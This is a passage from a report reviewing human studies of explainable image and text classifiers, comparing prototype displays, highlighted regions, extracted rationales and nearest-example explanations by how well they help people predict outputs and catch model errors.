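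Kim and colleagues also asked GradCAM and BagNet users which of the four species the model had chosen. When the model was wrong, GradCAM users identified its choice 53.6% of the time but picked the correct species only 26.4% of the time. Guessing would be right 25% of the time on either question.

Participants who saw prototypes also rated how similar each one looked to the matching part of the photograph. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, almost no relationship. For ProtoPNet, agreement would have produced a strong negative rank correlation, and the correlations in the two studies were −0.25 and −0.52. Neither was statistically significant, but the reported p-values imply only about ten data points each, so the ProtoPNet result is weak evidence that people and the model disagree.

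Participants still valued explanations, even though the explanations barely helped them find errors. On average, they said they would choose a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one.

These results apply to simplified displays. Kim and colleagues left out most of ProtoPNet's arithmetic, and ProtoTree users made only the last two decisions in a tree with up to ten steps. The participants were also not bird experts, who might learn more from seeing a matching beak.

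### Confirmation bias and other reasons for a good rating

Kim and colleagues attribute people's belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to search for, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour an existing belief. *What's the Difference?* (2026), following the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, describes this bias as a mostly unintentional part of everyday reasoning. The black car doors that seemed to match black wings suggest that it can easily affect how people read prototype displays.

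Confirmation bias could therefore also explain any favourable rating. Researchers can test for it by collecting ratings for wrong predictions too. If people find the explanations equally convincing whether the model is right or wrong, their approval is a poor measure of the evidence. By this test, the case for confirmation bias in *HIVE* is strongest for GradCAM and ProtoTree. ProtoPNet's 53.6% is statistically indistinguishable from chance (50%), so those participants may have been unsure rather than biased. *HIVE* also had no group without explanations, so it couldn't measure how much the explanations added to participants' belief.

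Inattention could also produce good ratings, because someone who skips an explanation and accepts the label may look just like someone the explanation convinced. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants often did not read explanations in detail.

Better decisions are stronger evidence than ratings that an explanation helps, but they too need a comparison with meaningless explanations. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment on detecting deceptive texts. People made better decisions when they were shown two similar texts, words highlighted by LIME, or even words highlighted at random. Doing better than with no explanation is therefore weak evidence that the explanation's content helped.

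### Predicting the output from unconvincing matches

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, objected to parts of *HIVE*'s design. They thought that rating scales were unreliable, that rectangular boxes could cover too much of the picture, and that hiding the similarity scores misrepresented how the models work. In their own study, they replaced the boxes with outlines around the strongest response. Their participants, also from Mechanical Turk, compared pairs of examples and could answer "both" or "none".

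Researchers tested six part-prototype networks on birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and related animals. Two of the networks have not come up earlier in this report. Deformable ProtoPNet lets the pieces of a prototype shift position, and SPARROW adds training terms that encourage distinct, coherent prototypes. Participants judged whether a prototype marked a relevant, recognisable part, and whether it showed the same thing as the matching region of a new photograph. In a separate experiment, participants tried to predict the model's output from its ten strongest matches.

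| Design | Acceptable prototypes | Matches that looked alike | Outputs predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

People found most of the prototypes acceptable but fewer than half of the matches convincing, yet they usually predicted the output. They may have relied little on the pictures, because the display also showed each prototype's class number and its similarity relative to the strongest match. If seven of the ten prototypes belong to class 12, the output is probably class 12, whatever the patches look like. This counting is much harder with ProtoPool, where each prototype can belong to several classes.

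Davoodi and colleagues also used only images for which the top ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the full network's decision. On birds, ProtoPool met this condition for only 12% of images, so even its low score comes from unusually easy cases.

By contrast, *HIVE*'s participants saw no class numbers or scores. When ProtoPNet was right, they picked the correct species, which was also its output, 54.5% of the time. The experiments differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that people predict ProtoPNet's output mainly from its score sheet and much less from the likeness between patches. A readable score sheet is still useful for checking how the matches add up, but it doesn't help a reader judge whether the matches are good.

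### How much selected text a reader needs

A reader may understand the selected text without knowing why the selector chose it. In Zheng and colleagues' study, students did little better than chance at predicting a selector's choices, but this result doesn't show whether people can use a rationale once they have it.

Shen, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022), using LimitedInk, an extractive classifier that can select a fixed share of a text. For 100 film reviews that it had classified correctly, they produced rationales containing 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the words. For comparison, they made random selections of the same length, broken into a similar number of pieces. The 110 participants guessed whether each full review was positive or negative, and nobody saw the same review twice.

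At the shortest length, participants were right 61% of the time with LimitedInk's selections and 63% with random ones. The table gives the participants' F1 scores for identifying negative reviews.

| Share of the review shown | Selected text | Random text |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The selections became clearly better than random text as they grew longer, but adding more text helped little beyond about 40% of the review. Previous work on the same reviews usually selected 10% to 30%. A predictor has trained on thousands of these short fragments, but a person may lack the context to interpret them. Penalising every selected word, as Lei and colleagues' training loss does, may therefore make rationales less useful to readers.

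The best length probably also depends on the form of the text, since people judged film reviews well from FRESH's continuous passages. Shen and colleagues tested only one classifier on one kind of text. Because they used only reviews that the classifier got right, the results don't show whether longer rationales would help people catch its mistakes.

### Highlighted regions against nearest examples

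The most direct comparisons of the two styles used post-hoc explanations. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people without special training to accept or reject an image classifier's labels. Half worked on ImageNet's varied classes and half on 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw one kind of explanation.

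Three of the explanations were heat maps. GradCAM used gradients, as in *HIVE*. Extremal perturbation searched for the part of the photograph that best supported the label, so it is the closest of the three to an extractive rationale. The third came from a separate program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier. The alternative to heat maps was to show the three training images from the predicted class that were closest to the photograph in the classifier's latent space.

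| Added to the label and confidence | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the nearest images helped most. GradCAM did no better than the map that ignored the classifier, so any information it gave about the classifier's reasoning was of little use for this task. Nguyen and colleagues note that a heat map often highlights the main object whether the label is right or wrong. Nearby examples let people compare the image with the predicted class. If the classifier calls a bee-eater a lorikeet, for instance, three pictures of lorikeets show colours that the bee-eater doesn't have. Participants had already seen a definition and three random pictures of the predicted class before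 each question, so the benefit came from choosing examples close to the image, not simply from seeing what the class looks like.

On dogs, the nearest images and extremal perturbation made people's decisions significantly worse. The test used a deliberately difficult mixture in which about a third of the labels were right, a third were wrong, and a third were wrong because of crafted noise, so rejecting every label would have scored about 67%. On ordinary dog photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurs, people with the nearest images were right 82.9% of the time. A program that accepted any label with at least 50% confidence scored 81.1%, and people with heat maps or no explanation did worse than the program. With crafted noise, the nearest images often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and people accepted the wrong label.

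How much similar examples help therefore depends on whether the reader can see the differences that matter. This fits a broader conclusion in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) that different tasks may need different kinds of support. In a small follow-up, six machine-learning researchers using nearest images averaged 76.7%, and five using GradCAM averaged 68.0%. These participants were experts in the methods but not in dogs.

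### Showing the model's record on similar cases

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared the two styles on text and tables. Half of the 26 participants judged from a census profile whether someone earned more than $50,000, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each participant first judged 16 cases alone. They then saw the same cases with a model's predictions, half with feature scores or highlighted words from LIME and half with the two most similar training cases. Each similar case had its true label and the model's prediction for it.

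The model was right in 10 of the 16 cases, or 62.5%, because Chen and colleagues deliberately included many of its errors.

| Task | Alone | With features | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

People shown examples did better than they or the model did alone. The difference between examples and features was largest where the model was wrong. In 78 such decisions with features, participants were right 31 times before seeing the model's prediction and explanation, and 16 times after. In another 78 with examples, the number fell from 38 to 34. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) also cites several studies in which explanations made people rely more on a model whether or not it was right.

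Much of the benefit of examples seems to have come from seeing whether the model had classified similar cases correctly, rather than from seeing the cases themselves. In 23 of the 78 decisions, the model had misclassified both similar cases, and participants correctly overrode its prediction 20 times. In the other 55, they did so only 14 times. Whenever the model had misclassified both similar cases, its prediction for the new case was also wrong. An earlier study by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, which showed only examples that the model had classified correctly, found no advantage for examples over features.

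Participants did not reliably know which type of explanation helped them more. Eleven preferred features and ten preferred examples, but seven of those eleven had done better with examples. Features seemed easier to take in, while examples took more thought. This complicates the view in *Comparables XAI* (2026) that examples have outperformed other explanations because they are intuitive.

Chen and colleagues describe their numbers as exploratory. The sample was small, most participants had experience with machine learning, and everyone had to think aloud, which probably made them more attentive than ordinary users.

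### From post-hoc explanations to built-in ones

People see only the words and pictures, not the computation that produced them, so findings about what is easy to read or compare should also apply to built-in explanations of the same form. One of Chen and colleagues' participants complained that highlighting made them "think less" about the rest of the biography, and a built-in rationale shown within the full text could have the same effect.

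Findings about noticing errors carry over less well, because they depend on what information the explanation contains. LIME's highlights can misrepresent a model, which may be partly why they failed. With a rationale that has the exclusion guarantee, readers would at least know which words the predictor received. They would have good reason to doubt the prediction if those words were irrelevant, but they would not get this warning if the selector always found plausible words.

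Post-hoc displays of similar cases had advantages over built-in prototypes. Nguyen and colleagues could search all the training images of a class for the nearest three, while ProtoPNet stores only ten patches per class. A standard prototype display also doesn't show how often the model is wrong on cases like the new one. A designer could add this information post hoc by listing labelled cases near the input, preferably ones kept out of training, with the model's prediction for each.

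*HIVE* gives a closer comparison because both of its models have built-in explanations. BagNet highlights regions, and ProtoPNet shows similar parts. When the model was right, ProtoPNet's users picked the correct species more often than BagNet's users (54.5% against 45.6%), but they were only slightly better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. BagNet is an imperfect stand-in for an extractive classifier, because it adds up evidence from the whole photograph instead of predicting from a selected part.
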